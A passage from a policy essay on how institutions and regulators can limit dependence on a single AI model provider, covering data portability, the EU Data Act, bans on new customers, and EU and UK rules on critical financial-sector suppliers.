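*Portability* means being able to move to another provider without starting again. An institution can keep its own copies of its data, instructions and test results, and regularly check that a second model can use them. If this cut each move from ten days to five, it would halve the cost of withdrawal. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch. But a new provider's model may behave differently even with the same instructions, so a hospital would still have to test it before trusting it with patients.

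Regulators can also impose smaller limits first. They could stop a provider from taking new customers, block one dangerous function, or keep the system out of critical work until the provider fixes a problem. The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth worked in a similar way, since existing customers kept their accounts. A ban on new customers is most useful early. In the example, it would be much better to impose one at 200 institutions than at 300, when withdrawal would no longer be credible. However, such a ban would not protect existing users or affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

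Financial regulators have gone furthest in planning for the loss of a technology supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare and test plans for leaving the suppliers that support their important functions. European authorities also designate critical suppliers, partly by how hard they are to replace. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many firms reach AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a critical supplier.

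Britain's rules for critical suppliers to the financial system also took effect in January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, which must test how they would cope with severe disruption and prepare for the end of their services. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

These rules cover only finance, so a hospital or an army could still become dependent on a single model without any comparable plan. The power to suspend a critical supplier is also hard to use, because regulators designate a company largely because losing it would do serious harm, and they would hesitate to suspend it for the same reason. Requiring banks to test their exit plans is probably more valuable, since it reduces that harm.
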